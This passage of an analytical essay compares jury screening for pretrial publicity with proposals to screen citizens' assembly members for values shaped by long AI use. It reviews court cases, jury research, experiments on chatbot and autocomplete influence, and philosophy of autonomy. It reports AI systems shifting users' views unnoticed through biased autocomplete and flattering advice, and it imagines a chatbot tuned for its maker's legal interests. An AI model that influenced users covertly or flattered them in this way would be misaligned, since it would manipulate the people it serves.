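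Courts also have a practical reason for their approach, since a judge who removed everyone with a possible bias would need a much larger pool and might never finish selecting a jury. In the study that Plaintiff Magazine describes, judges expected an average judge to excuse almost all of the jurors in question, while lawyers expected about half to be excused. The researchers suggested that judges might decide differently in a real courtroom, where each ruling affects the other jurors. Judges there also have a trial to start, which gives them a reason to believe people who say they can be fair.

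### Two juries that could not avoid the subject

On 27 April 2026, a federal court in Oakland chose jurors for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's conversion into a for-profit business. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and the lawyers questioned 40 people for five hours. Most expressed negative or neutral opinions of the two men, and some particularly resented Musk's work for the Trump administration.

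Only one person said he could not put his feelings about Musk aside, and the judge removed him for cause. She refused the other requests to remove people for personal bias because she was convinced these people respected the court and were willing to put their feelings aside. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, and noted that many people dislike Altman too. Each side then used its five peremptory strikes, and nine people were seated.

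The only person the judge removed for bias was the one who considered himself biased. The others may well have been right about themselves. They had admitted disliking Musk, which suggests they were not hiding their feelings, and someone can dislike him and still read a contract accurately. But the judge had little to go on except their word and their manner, and the experiments give us reason to doubt both.

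The peremptory strikes could not remove much of the bias either. Musk's lawyers could remove five people, but dislike of him was common in the pool, so each replacement might dislike him too, even if the lawyers could identify every biased juror. A mistake mattered less than in a criminal trial because the verdict was advisory and the judge had the final decision.

In the other case, in Los Angeles, a young plaintiff identified as K.G.M. accused Meta and Google's YouTube of addicting minors to social media. Questioning began on 30 January 2026, after the lawyers gave short opening statements. *Jurors raise parental responsibility in social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that some prospective jurors were sceptical of the plaintiff's claims and stressed parents' responsibility. *Jury takes shape for landmark US social media trial against Meta, YouTube* (Swift, 2026) reports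 that the following week lawyers asked about the companies, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, privacy, AI and people's relationships with their smartphones and social media.

Letting prospective jurors hear a little of the argument first is sensible, because lawyers could then observe their reactions instead of asking them to predict their own bias. Deciding what to do about those reactions is much harder. A belief that parents should control their children's phones could influence the verdict, but it is also an ordinary moral view of the kind juries are supposed to bring with them.

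The influence in this case was also harder to separate from the person than news coverage is. A juror can try to recall which articles she read about Tsarnaev, but she would have much more trouble saying how years of using a smartphone had affected her idea of normal use. A lawyer would struggle to find someone without that experience to compare her with. People who avoid smartphones may have strong opinions about them, so removing the users would not leave a neutral jury.

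### Who is missing after the screening

Any rule for removing jurors also changes what sort of people serve. The oldest argument about this concerns the death penalty. Irvin's judge removed 103 people because they had conscientious objections to it, nearly two-thirds of the 162 who had not been removed for fixed opinions about his guilt.

In Witherspoon v. Illinois (1968), the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' power to remove jurors who oppose the death penalty. Illinois had let them remove anyone with scruples about capital punishment, and nearly half of the pool was removed for this reason. The Court ruled that a state may not execute someone sentenced by a jury chosen this way, although it may still remove people who would never vote for death whatever the evidence. The Court let Witherspoon's conviction stand because it found too little evidence that these removals made juries more likely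 to convict.

More evidence had appeared by the time of Lockhart v. McCree (1986). The Court criticised the studies but assumed, for the sake of argument, that removing firm opponents of the death penalty makes juries somewhat more likely to convict. It still allowed the removals. It held that the fair cross-section requirement applies to the jury pool, not to the twelve people who serve. Even if it did apply to them, the Court reasoned, people who share only an attitude that would stop them from following the law are not a distinctive group in the way that women or Black Americans are. The Court also held that impartiality requires jurors who will each apply the law, not a balance of viewpoints. Finally, it recognised that states have a legitimate interest in letting one jury decide both guilt and sentence.

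The Court defended its view of impartiality by noting that the same twelve jurors could have been picked by chance. That is a fair answer for a single trial, but over hundreds of trials chance would sometimes favour the prosecution and sometimes the defence, while this rule always removes people from the same side.

The rule may even make the jury more susceptible to publicity. Bakhshay and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Brooke Butler in which people eligible to serve in death penalty cases were more likely than those a court would exclude to find the defendant guilty and to think that pretrial publicity would have little effect on the defendant's rights. Those whose verdicts showed a bias from publicity overwhelmingly said they could be impartial. When a court removes opponents of the death penalty and then asks the remaining people whether publicity has affected them, it is asking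 a group that tends to underestimate the problem.

Screening people by what they have seen online would tend to remove younger jurors. Among American adults under 30, 59% use TikTok, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 26% of those aged 50 to 64 and 10% of the oldest group, according to *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22*. A court that removed every TikTok user would keep 90% of the oldest group but only 41% of the youngest. No court does this, and using TikTok is not the same as watching videos about a case. But the essay warns that lawyers who strike people for seeing viral posts could also make juries older, though to a lesser degree. Its main example is Luigi Mangione, who was 26 when police arrested him over the killing of the head of a health insurance company, and who attracted many admirers online. Removing people who had seen viral posts about him would leave him with an older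 jury.

The essay argues that this could violate the fair cross-section requirement. Under Duren v. Missouri (1979), a defendant must show that the missing people are a distinctive group, that the group is underrepresented relative to its share of the community, and that the selection process systematically causes this. Courts have usually refused to treat an age group as distinctive because everyone grows out of it. The essay argues that a generation nonetheless keeps its shared experiences, such as growing up with the internet, for as long as its members can serve.

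That reply is reasonable, but it does not address Lockhart. If the requirement applies only to the pool, a lawyer who strikes young people after questioning them has not violated it. The essay also gives no count of how many young people lawyers remove for this reason. Its practical point is stronger than its constitutional one. When exposure is concentrated in one group, a court cannot remove exposed jurors without also losing much of that group's experience and opinions.

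### Moving the trial instead

A court can avoid some of this bias by moving the trial to a place where fewer people know about the case, which lawyers call a change of venue. A judge moved the trial of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, to Colorado. The defendant gives up the right to a trial in the district where the crime took place, but the court does not have to find unbiased jurors in a community saturated with news of the case.

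Moving a trial reduces jurors' exposure to news coverage only if the new place received less of it. Irvin's trial moved only to the next county, which received the same newspapers and broadcasts. Tsarnaev's judge thought that New York and Washington had seen as much coverage of the bombing as Boston. If a story spreads on social media, perhaps no American city is far enough away to avoid it, although people elsewhere would still have less personal connection to the crime.

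Lawyers can also check for prejudice before they question jurors. Curtner and Kassier, in *Not in Our Town*, recommend public opinion surveys to measure how publicity has affected a community. People answer these surveys without a judge and other jurors listening, and lawyers can ask the same questions in another district and compare the results.

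## What does long use of AI do to people's values?

Citizens who join a deliberation today may already have spent months or years asking a chatbot about a rash, a quarrel with a sister or a story in the news, and letting a writing assistant finish their emails. Most experiments on AI influence instead test a single conversation in which researchers have told the chatbot to change someone's mind, as Teng and colleagues did with judgments of immorality.

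Everyday use may influence people less than such conversations do, because the chatbot usually has no side to argue and the user picks the subject. But it lasts long enough to change habits, such as whom people ask for advice and what they check for themselves. Researchers can't observe those changes in a single conversation.

None of the longitudinal studies below settles whether everyday use of AI changes people's values. The longest lasted four weeks, and none compared the moral or political values of people who used AI with those of similar people who didn't. The researchers instead measured related things, such as whom people want to confide in and how well they judge news on their own.

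### A month of daily conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, came closest to testing everyday use. Working with OpenAI, they asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. At the start and end, 981 people said whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

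| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI, start | Would choose AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

People who kept to non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day, but their preferences hardly changed, so a month of chatbot use did not in itself make people want to confide in AI. In the free-choice group, which most resembles everyday use, the share choosing AI rose by almost 11 percentage points more than in the non-personal group, although fewer than a tenth of the free-choice group's conversations were about emotional support.

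The experiment had no group without AI, and only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the conditions for the analysis. The groups also differed at the start by up to 11 points. Chance would rarely produce such a gap if the groups were about equal in size, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, which partly addresses this problem. They did not observe whom participants actually turned to.

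Wanting to confide in a chatbot can affect who influences a person later, even though it is not a moral value. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or with a human stranger. Of those who had talked with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. If each conversation makes another more likely, exposure to AI can grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

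*Tailored to you* describes a five-day experiment by Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, to test whether a chatbot that remembers its users affects them more. The experimenters found that how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to people depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day.

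The same paper cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues that bear more directly on values. Flattering advice about a conflict made people less inclined to act for the other person's benefit. Someone who gets such advice after every quarrel might gradually expect less of herself, but the experiments were too short to test this.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Many people encounter AI as autocomplete that offers to finish their sentences. A team led by Cornell University researchers asked 2,582 people to write about contested issues, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Some participants saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had deliberately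 biased towards one side.

These participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, even when they used none of its suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Most did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. Telling people that the assistant was biased, whether beforehand or afterwards, did not help, said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers.

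The warnings failed, which matters for deliberation because a warning is the easiest protection an organiser could offer. But commercial assistants rarely push one side of the death penalty debate so consistently, and a shift after one writing session may not last. An earlier experiment in this line of research, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), described the effect of a single session on participants as "likely transient, inconsequential", but that description does not cover daily writing with the same assistant.

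In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence writers. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people, asked them what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The suggestions took a fixed position on whether social media is good for society and appeared when the writer paused for about two seconds. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the suggested idea. They still felt in full control because they could edit everything.

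When the assistant raised a topic, the finished essay was more likely to cover it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. This may explain why the Cornell team found changed attitudes in people who rejected the suggested words, since they had still read and thought about them.

When many people use the same assistant, their writing can become more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports this effect. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) gives an example from this research, in which Indian writers using AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. But similar wording does not establish that people's values have become similar. A writer may accept a bland sentence about Diwali because she is in a hurry, and still celebrate the festival exactly as before.

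AI can misrepresent people's opinions without changing them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had used AI. Many writers objected to these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Anyone who collects citizens' values from written submissions could therefore get a distorted picture of those values.

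### Judging the news without help

A citizen's values might stay the same while she becomes worse at telling which claims are true. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake and then discussed them with a chatbot. Afterwards they judged new items without help.

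The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. But when they judged new items straight after the conversation, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from failing to spot fakes.

The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting harm, because people had then gone two weeks without the chatbot. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Some of the larger decline may reflect tiredness, or a habit of leaning on the chatbot that wears off between sessions. No group did the same task without AI, so people might also just have become bored. The study shows that four weeks with this chatbot did not teach people to spot fakes, but it does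 not show that the chatbot permanently damaged their ability.

Participants were poor judges of what was happening to them. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and ended up believing that the chatbot had taught them something, while the group's unaided accuracy was falling. Another 15 relied on their own judgment throughout, 8 became more sceptical, and 14 became more passive. But these categories are rough. The paper uses the same quote from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

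Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks passed. This was reasonable, because the researchers had already removed the news items that the chatbot misjudged. Everyday chatbots make mistakes, so the same habit would be riskier outside the experiment.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Companies hold records of enormous numbers of AI conversations, and pollsters can ask people how much they use AI. But a difference in values between heavy users and everyone else would not by itself show that AI caused it, because people choose whether and how to use AI, and the reasons for their choice may also affect their values.

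Suppose half of a population likes new things and the other half does not. Of those who like new things, 80% use AI heavily and 70% support some social reform. Of the others, 20% use AI heavily and 30% support the reform. Then 62% of heavy users support the reform, compared with 38% of the rest, even though AI has no effect on anyone's opinion in this example.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or education, and following the same people over time also helps. But an event they haven't measured can still change both people's AI use and their values. A man going through a divorce may start confiding in a chatbot and also change his mind about what matters in life, and his chat history would make it look as though the chatbot had changed his mind.

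Even experiments can contain comparisons that were not randomized. Shi and colleagues found that people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end of the month. They had randomly assigned the topic, but not the amount of validation. People who were growing to like the chatbot may have told it more about their problems and so received more validation.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of how to study people's interactions with AI over time, says that chat logs are not designed to reveal causes. It says they are still useful because they show what people do outside the laboratory, and because long records can track how use spreads and changes. Logs are therefore good evidence of how much advice people seek and on what subjects, but they reveal little about what people's values would have been without that advice.

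### When the next AI learns from today's users

Even a small influence could matter if developers train the next AI on people's values that earlier AI has changed, because the influence would then compound.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a version of this loop between one person and a personal assistant. The person has values V, and the assistant keeps a record M of what it has learned about them. At each step the record moves a share λ of the way towards the person's present values:

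new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

The assistant's advice pulls the person towards the record by α(M − V). Because M lags behind V, this draws people back towards their earlier values. The model also includes friends, chance and learning from experience. Learning pulls people by a share w towards the values that best suit current conditions.

If those conditions change at a steady speed v, then without friends or chance the equations imply that a person ends up behind them by

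(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. The assistant doubles that gap if α equals λ, and makes it six times as large if the record updates at only a fifth of that speed. The user may not notice, because in the model people trust an assistant that matches their own values, whether or not those values still fit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Tomašev and colleagues assumed the pull towards the past instead of measuring it. In their model, lagging behind society also counts as a loss, but a person who is slow to join a cruel trend may be better for it. The researchers acknowledge this and say that resisting some social changes may be a moral duty.

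A simpler calculation shows what could happen when one AI replaces another. Suppose developers measure the public's average position on a 100-point scale, but training always shifts the new AI b points from that average in the same direction. Before the next AI arrives, people move a share k of the way towards the current one. The public then moves kb points with each AI. If k is 10% and b is 5, the public moves half a point with each AI, or five points after ten AIs.

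Every comparison of the AI with the public would find the same five-point difference, so developers would see no sign that the public's views were shifting. Surveys taken years apart could show the shift, but not its cause. The loop shifts people's views only if the AI's error stays in the same direction. If b is zero, the AI only repeats what people already think, and their views don't change.

Parts of such a loop already exist. Bhat and colleagues point out that future models will probably learn from text that people wrote with AI. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study in which a chatbot inferred participants' values from a few weeks of casual conversation, and researchers then asked them what they thought of the result. If developers gathered values this way, AI would influence both what people value and how those values are recorded.

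*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested one step in this process in the laboratory. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging what is right, and no experiment has followed people's values through several generations of AI.

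Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should ask how AI changes people's preferences rather than treat those preferences as fixed targets. They also note that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so the wording of the question influences the answer. A deliberation without AI would therefore also shape participants' values through its questions, briefings and discussions, though the public can at least inspect these.

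### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

There is a good case that this worry is exaggerated. People use AI for different things, and a programmer fixing code gets little moral advice. Models also differ in their biases. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI advice that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's judgments more stereotyped, and advice that challenged those stereotypes had the opposite effect. If people use systems with opposing biases, some of the influence may cancel out.

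People also don't accept everything they read. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI if it came with poor reasons. Family, work, school, friends and news influence values at the same time. In the calculation above, suppose that these influences pull the public back by a share w of its distance from where it would otherwise be. The movement then stops at kb/w points. If w equals k, the public never moves more than five points, however many AIs follow.

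Deep values may be especially hard to change. Kanwal and Tran distinguish among passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence, which tend to persist. A month of conversations with an AI could change whom someone confides in without changing how much she cares about fairness.

Long use of AI seems more likely to influence most adults' values slightly and unevenly than to change them wholesale. But using a variety of systems offers less protection if the most popular ones favor the same values. Bhat and colleagues report that language models often reflect dominant American values more than those of other cultures, and switching between such models would not cancel that bias. People also can't easily resist an influence they don't notice, as the autocomplete experiment showed.

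Adults may also be the wrong people to study. Kanwal and Tran cite Ronald Inglehart's argument that early-life conditions shape people's core values. Participants in both month-long studies were about 40 on average, so they had formed most of their values before chatbots existed. Someone who has asked a chatbot for advice since age twelve might be affected differently.

Not every change in people's values is a loss. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. A man who becomes kinder to his neighbours after a chatbot explains their religion has been influenced by AI, and he may be grateful for it. But a survey of his present values would give the same results whether he had learned something or been manipulated.

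### How this differs from pretrial publicity

The research on juries offers the best evidence that earlier influence can survive a careful procedure. But news about a trial concerns one defendant and a limited set of facts, while people can use AI for any subject. A deliberation about what AI should value is just as broad, so nobody could list all the topics on which AI might have influenced the members. This breadth may also weaken the influence on any one question, because most conversations with AI have nothing to do with that question, whereas future jurors can see the same damaging fact about a murder defendant in the news every day.

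News coverage leaves a public record, so Dawud Mu'Min's lawyers could give the judge 47 newspaper articles, and researchers could count how many stories about a case were negative. Chatbot conversations are private, and two users who ask the same question may get different answers. Companies may keep logs, but the public can't read them, and a log of accepted suggestions would not include people who changed their minds after rejecting the suggested text.

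Researchers studying the Sean Bell case found people in Boston who had hardly heard of it. People untouched by AI are becoming much harder to find. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. But even people who never open a chatbot read emails, articles and posts that others wrote with one. Röttger and colleagues found that the more the AI had distorted such text, the more it persuaded readers. In countries where AI is common, people with no exposure may soon be too few and too unusual to show what the others would have thought without AI.

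The fourth difference is the most speculative. A juror who has read about a confession can still judge herself by an idea of fairness she learned elsewhere, even if she judges badly. Someone who has spent years asking AI which sources are reliable, which arguments are reasonable and whether she was unfair to a friend may have learned her idea of fairness partly from AI. If so, she would be checking herself for bias using a standard that AI helped form, and she could honestly find none. People can misjudge AI's influence, as the writers who felt in control and the participants who believed they had learned to spot fakes did. But neither study shows that their standards had changed, and no one seems to have tested this.

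### Taking the help away

Isolation from AI would also remove help that people have come to depend on. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a paper by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, compares the skills of deliberation to muscles, which weaken without exercise. These skills include examining one's own values, weighing evidence and listening to people who disagree. The paper borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which is to take a tool away and see whether the skill remains. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one.

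People were more accurate with Rani and colleagues' chatbot, but the gain disappeared when they judged new items alone. Rani and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. DemocracyNext considers it plausible that relying on AI weakens reasoning, but says the evidence is not yet firm.

Losing access to a chatbot would affect some members more than others. A member who reads easily and enjoys debate might hardly notice. Another might have used one for years to translate official letters, explain unfamiliar words or set out the arguments on each side. Without it, she might follow the most confident speaker at her table. If the assembly then reached a different conclusion from one that had used AI, the organisers could not tell whether they had removed AI's influence on members' values or only made it harder for some members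 to work out and express their views.

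## Could citizens be screened for values formed through long AI use?

Isolating the members of a citizens' assembly can't undo years of AI influence, so organisers might try to choose members who have been influenced less. Courts have the same problem with publicity. They remove some jurors, ask others to set aside what they have heard, and postpone or move trials. Lawyers also search jurors' public posts. Each of these measures has a rough counterpart for a citizens' assembly.

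National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) advises defence lawyers to ask prospective jurors whether they use generative AI and whether they know that it sometimes gives false information. The advice is meant to guard against a juror asking a chatbot about the law during the trial and believing a wrong answer. Applying a court's remedies to values formed over years of AI use would go beyond current courtroom practice, and organisers would have to work out most of the details themselves.

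### Excluding heavy users

The simplest counterpart to a challenge for cause is a cut-off that excludes anyone who uses AI more than a certain amount. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people, half of them under 40, and 80% of the younger people and 40% of the older ones use AI heavily.

| | Invited | Heavy users | Left after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 40 and over | 500 | 200 | 300 |
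| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The share of people under 40 falls from 50% to 25%. Organisers could restore it with a quota reserving half the seats for the 100 younger people who remain. But those 100 are the fifth of their age group who use AI least, and they may differ from the other 400 in education, work or attitude to technology. The assembly would have the right mix of ages but still lack the experience of most young people.

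In the United States today, the effect would probably be smaller. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Adults under 50 are the most likely to use them, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but use is rising across age groups. If daily use counts as heavy, and younger people are still twice as likely as older people to be heavy users, the cut-off would remove 32% of the younger group and 16% of the older. That leaves 760 people, 45% of them under 40. (The two-to-one ratio comes from the example, not from Pew.)

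The distortion could grow as more people use chatbots. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use them rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

A cut-off based on the amount of AI use would also be a poor test of whether AI had shaped someone's values. Pew Research Center found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work, but only 13% of adults use them for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. A programmer whose chatbot checks code all day would fail the test, while a woman who asks one question a week, about whether she owes her brother an apology, would pass even if the answers had gradually changed her idea of what people owe each other.

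Asking about political use would be more specific, but it would miss many opinions formed through other uses. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of American adults use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to dispute a rent increase may form an opinion about landlords and still truthfully say that he has never asked it about politics.

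The people left after the exclusion would not be neutral about AI either. More Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, and some people presumably avoid chatbots for that reason. An assembly on what AI should value would then be made up of the people who have used it least and perhaps distrust it most. *The Sixth Amendment’s Catch-22* raises a similar concern about juries, since young jurors who know AI tools may be better at noticing fabricated images or video.

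### Asking people to set AI's influence aside

An American juror who has formed an opinion about a case may still serve if she can lay it aside and decide on the evidence. Organisers could likewise ask citizens whether they can set aside what they have absorbed from AI. But jurors judge their own impartiality badly even when the influence is a news story they remember reading, and the source of a value is harder to trace. To answer correctly, a citizen would have to know which of her opinions came from a chatbot and which of those she would have reached anyway.

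The philosopher Christman thinks that governing oneself depends on being able to reflect on one's own values. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he considers a similar difficulty, the objection that this seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Even a citizen who knew exactly which of her values a chatbot had influenced would find it hard to follow the instruction to ignore them. A juror who ignores a confession she read about in the newspaper can still decide on the trial evidence, but a citizen who ignores her view of privacy has only her other values to judge by, and the chatbot may have influenced those too.

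The question could still be a useful exercise, since self-reflection is one of the skills DemocracyNext wants assemblies to train. Members could spend an hour discussing where their views on an issue came from and whether they had ever heard the opposing case, without anyone losing a seat over their answers.

### Reading people's chat logs

Lawyers may look at prospective jurors' public social media profiles as long as they don't contact the jurors, according to *The Sixth Amendment’s Catch-22*. An assembly's organisers would learn far more from chat logs, because people write things to a chatbot that they would never post. A fifth of American adults use chatbots for medical advice. If organisers required these logs, some people would have to hand over a record of their illnesses or marital troubles to get a seat in an assembly that lasts a few weekends.

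Asking for consent would protect people but make the screening less reliable. Those with the most private conversations have the most reason to refuse, and they may also be the people whom AI has influenced most. Organisers could not tell whether someone who refused was hiding strong AI influence or valued her privacy.

The logs would also be incomplete, since people use several systems, delete conversations and share accounts. Someone would have to interpret years of text for each candidate, and in practice that job would probably go to an AI model. The model's criteria for undue influence would then partly determine who may discuss what AI should value.

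Even complete logs would not show how AI use had affected a person, which is the most important fact. According to National Law Review, a court that suspects a juror consulted AI has to establish which chatbot she used, what she asked, what answer she got and how the answer affected the deliberations. Logs can establish only the first three. A program on an assembly member's own device could instead count her conversations about the assembly's subject and report only the total. This would protect her privacy much better, but the total would not show whether the conversations had changed her mind.

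### Waiting, or recruiting elsewhere

Future members could stop using AI for a washout period before they meet, much as a court might postpone a trial. Ten weeks might remove most of the effect of a single conversation, but perhaps much less of the influence of years of use.

A ten-week washout would require participants to stop using AI, and many of those who use chatbots at work would need their employer's permission. Retired people could comply more easily, so the washout might shift the membership in the same direction as a cut-off, but less visibly. Organisers would also have to decide whether reading an AI summary at the top of a search page counts as use, and how to check.

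Recruiting citizens where few people use AI would be like changing a trial's venue. A court can move a trial because jurors in Denver can judge a bombing in Oklahoma City on the same evidence and under the same law. But an assembly's members are supposed to represent the population they come from. If organisers recruited only in villages where few people use AI, they would learn what those villagers value, which might differ from what the rest of the country values. The villagers might also be influenced by AI, since they read what other people have written with it.

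### What would an unbiased value be?

Excluding people, waiting and recruiting elsewhere all assume that organisers know what they are trying to remove. Courts know this in a trial because voir dire concerns one case and the law sets a standard of impartiality. No comparable standard exists for how heavily a person should weigh privacy against safety. A citizen who has never used AI also got her values from sources such as her parents, her school or television.

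Kanwal and Tran describe influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and not bad. They point out that many institutions try to change what people want, for example when moral education cultivates fairness and tolerance or public health programmes discourage smoking. They think AI's influence should be governed, since nobody can eliminate it.

Influence by AI can also be a form of learning. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Organisers who screened for AI influence would flag someone who gave up such a theory after talking to a chatbot, but admit someone who still believed it.

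To screen citizens, organisers would have to say which influences make a value less a person's own. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, have long disagreed about whether that depends on how someone came to hold a value or on what she thinks of it now.

### When is a value a person's own?

A woman might spend three years asking a chatbot how to deal with her father's drinking and, over that time, come to believe that AI systems should respect an adult's choices, even harmful ones.

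Some philosophers would want to know how the view developed. In *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020, first printed in 1993), Mele quotes conditions that John Christman proposed in 1991. Under these conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

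If the chatbot gave the woman reasons and she thought them over, she passes. Suppose instead that the company had tuned the chatbot to favour personal choice because this lowered its risk of lawsuits, and that she would have objected if she had known. Then she arguably fails, but an interview wouldn't reveal this, because she knows nothing about the tuning.

In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) describes two people with exactly the same beliefs and desires. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Only the first seems to govern herself, and since the two differ only in how they came to think as they do, the past seems to matter. If this is right, a questionnaire about current values cannot identify people whom AI has manipulated, however good the questions are.

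Mele's own tests also consider how a person acquired her values, but they concern more extreme cases. According to Weimer, Mele counts someone as compelled to hold a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and is now practically unable to give it up. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele describes manipulators who suddenly and radically change a person's values without consent. In one example, they give an exceptionally nice person the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and it is tempting to say that she isn't responsible for what she does the next morning.

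Mele is writing about responsibility for actions, not about who should sit in an assembly. Organisers who used his tests for screening would exclude almost nobody. The woman started the conversations herself, her view developed over three years, and she could presumably change it again. Autocomplete that shifts people's opinions without their noticing looks more like bypassing their judgment, but they could still revise those opinions later. Mele's tests pick out clear cases of manipulation, so passing them does not prove that a value is one's own.

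Freely choosing to use AI doesn't prove that a person governs the values she forms through it. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin for her research, later decides to stop, and can't. Weimer uses the case to argue that self-government includes control over whether one keeps a desire. By analogy, someone who freely chose to rely on a chatbot might still have lost control of an attitude she got from it, if she now wants to drop that attitude and can't.

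The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that if a person wholeheartedly supports his own desire, and it fits with his other attitudes, its history is irrelevant to his moral responsibility. In a passage that Mele quotes, Frankfurt writes that "it really does not matter how he got that way". Organisers who followed Frankfurt would ask the woman whether she supports her view without reservation, and she would say yes, whatever the company had done. People with mixed feelings would fail, whether or not AI had influenced them, and an assembly has good reason to want such people.

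Reflection is also a weak check if AI has influenced the standards people use to reflect. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) sets out the objection that manipulation can taint a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. Asking her to judge those judgments only repeats the problem. Kanwal and Tran's proposal has the same problem. They would judge an AI's influence partly by whether a person supports the outcome based on her final preferences, but a system that had changed those preferences enough would win her support. They therefore want separate protection against manipulation.

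Christman later moved to a mixed account. In the version Weimer describes, a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how it actually developed. Organisers could tell the woman about the tuning and ask whether she still holds her view. Weimer doubts that this handles every case, because if manipulators have rebuilt a person's mind, that person would be using the rebuilt mind to answer.

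But everyday chatbot use is very different from brainwashing, and Christman's later account suggests that organisers could tell all members what researchers know about how AI systems answer the assembly's questions, then ask them to think again. This would work better as a briefing than as an entrance test. If the woman changes her mind when she hears about the tuning, she is deliberating well, and there is no reason to exclude her.

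### Excluding people for how they learned

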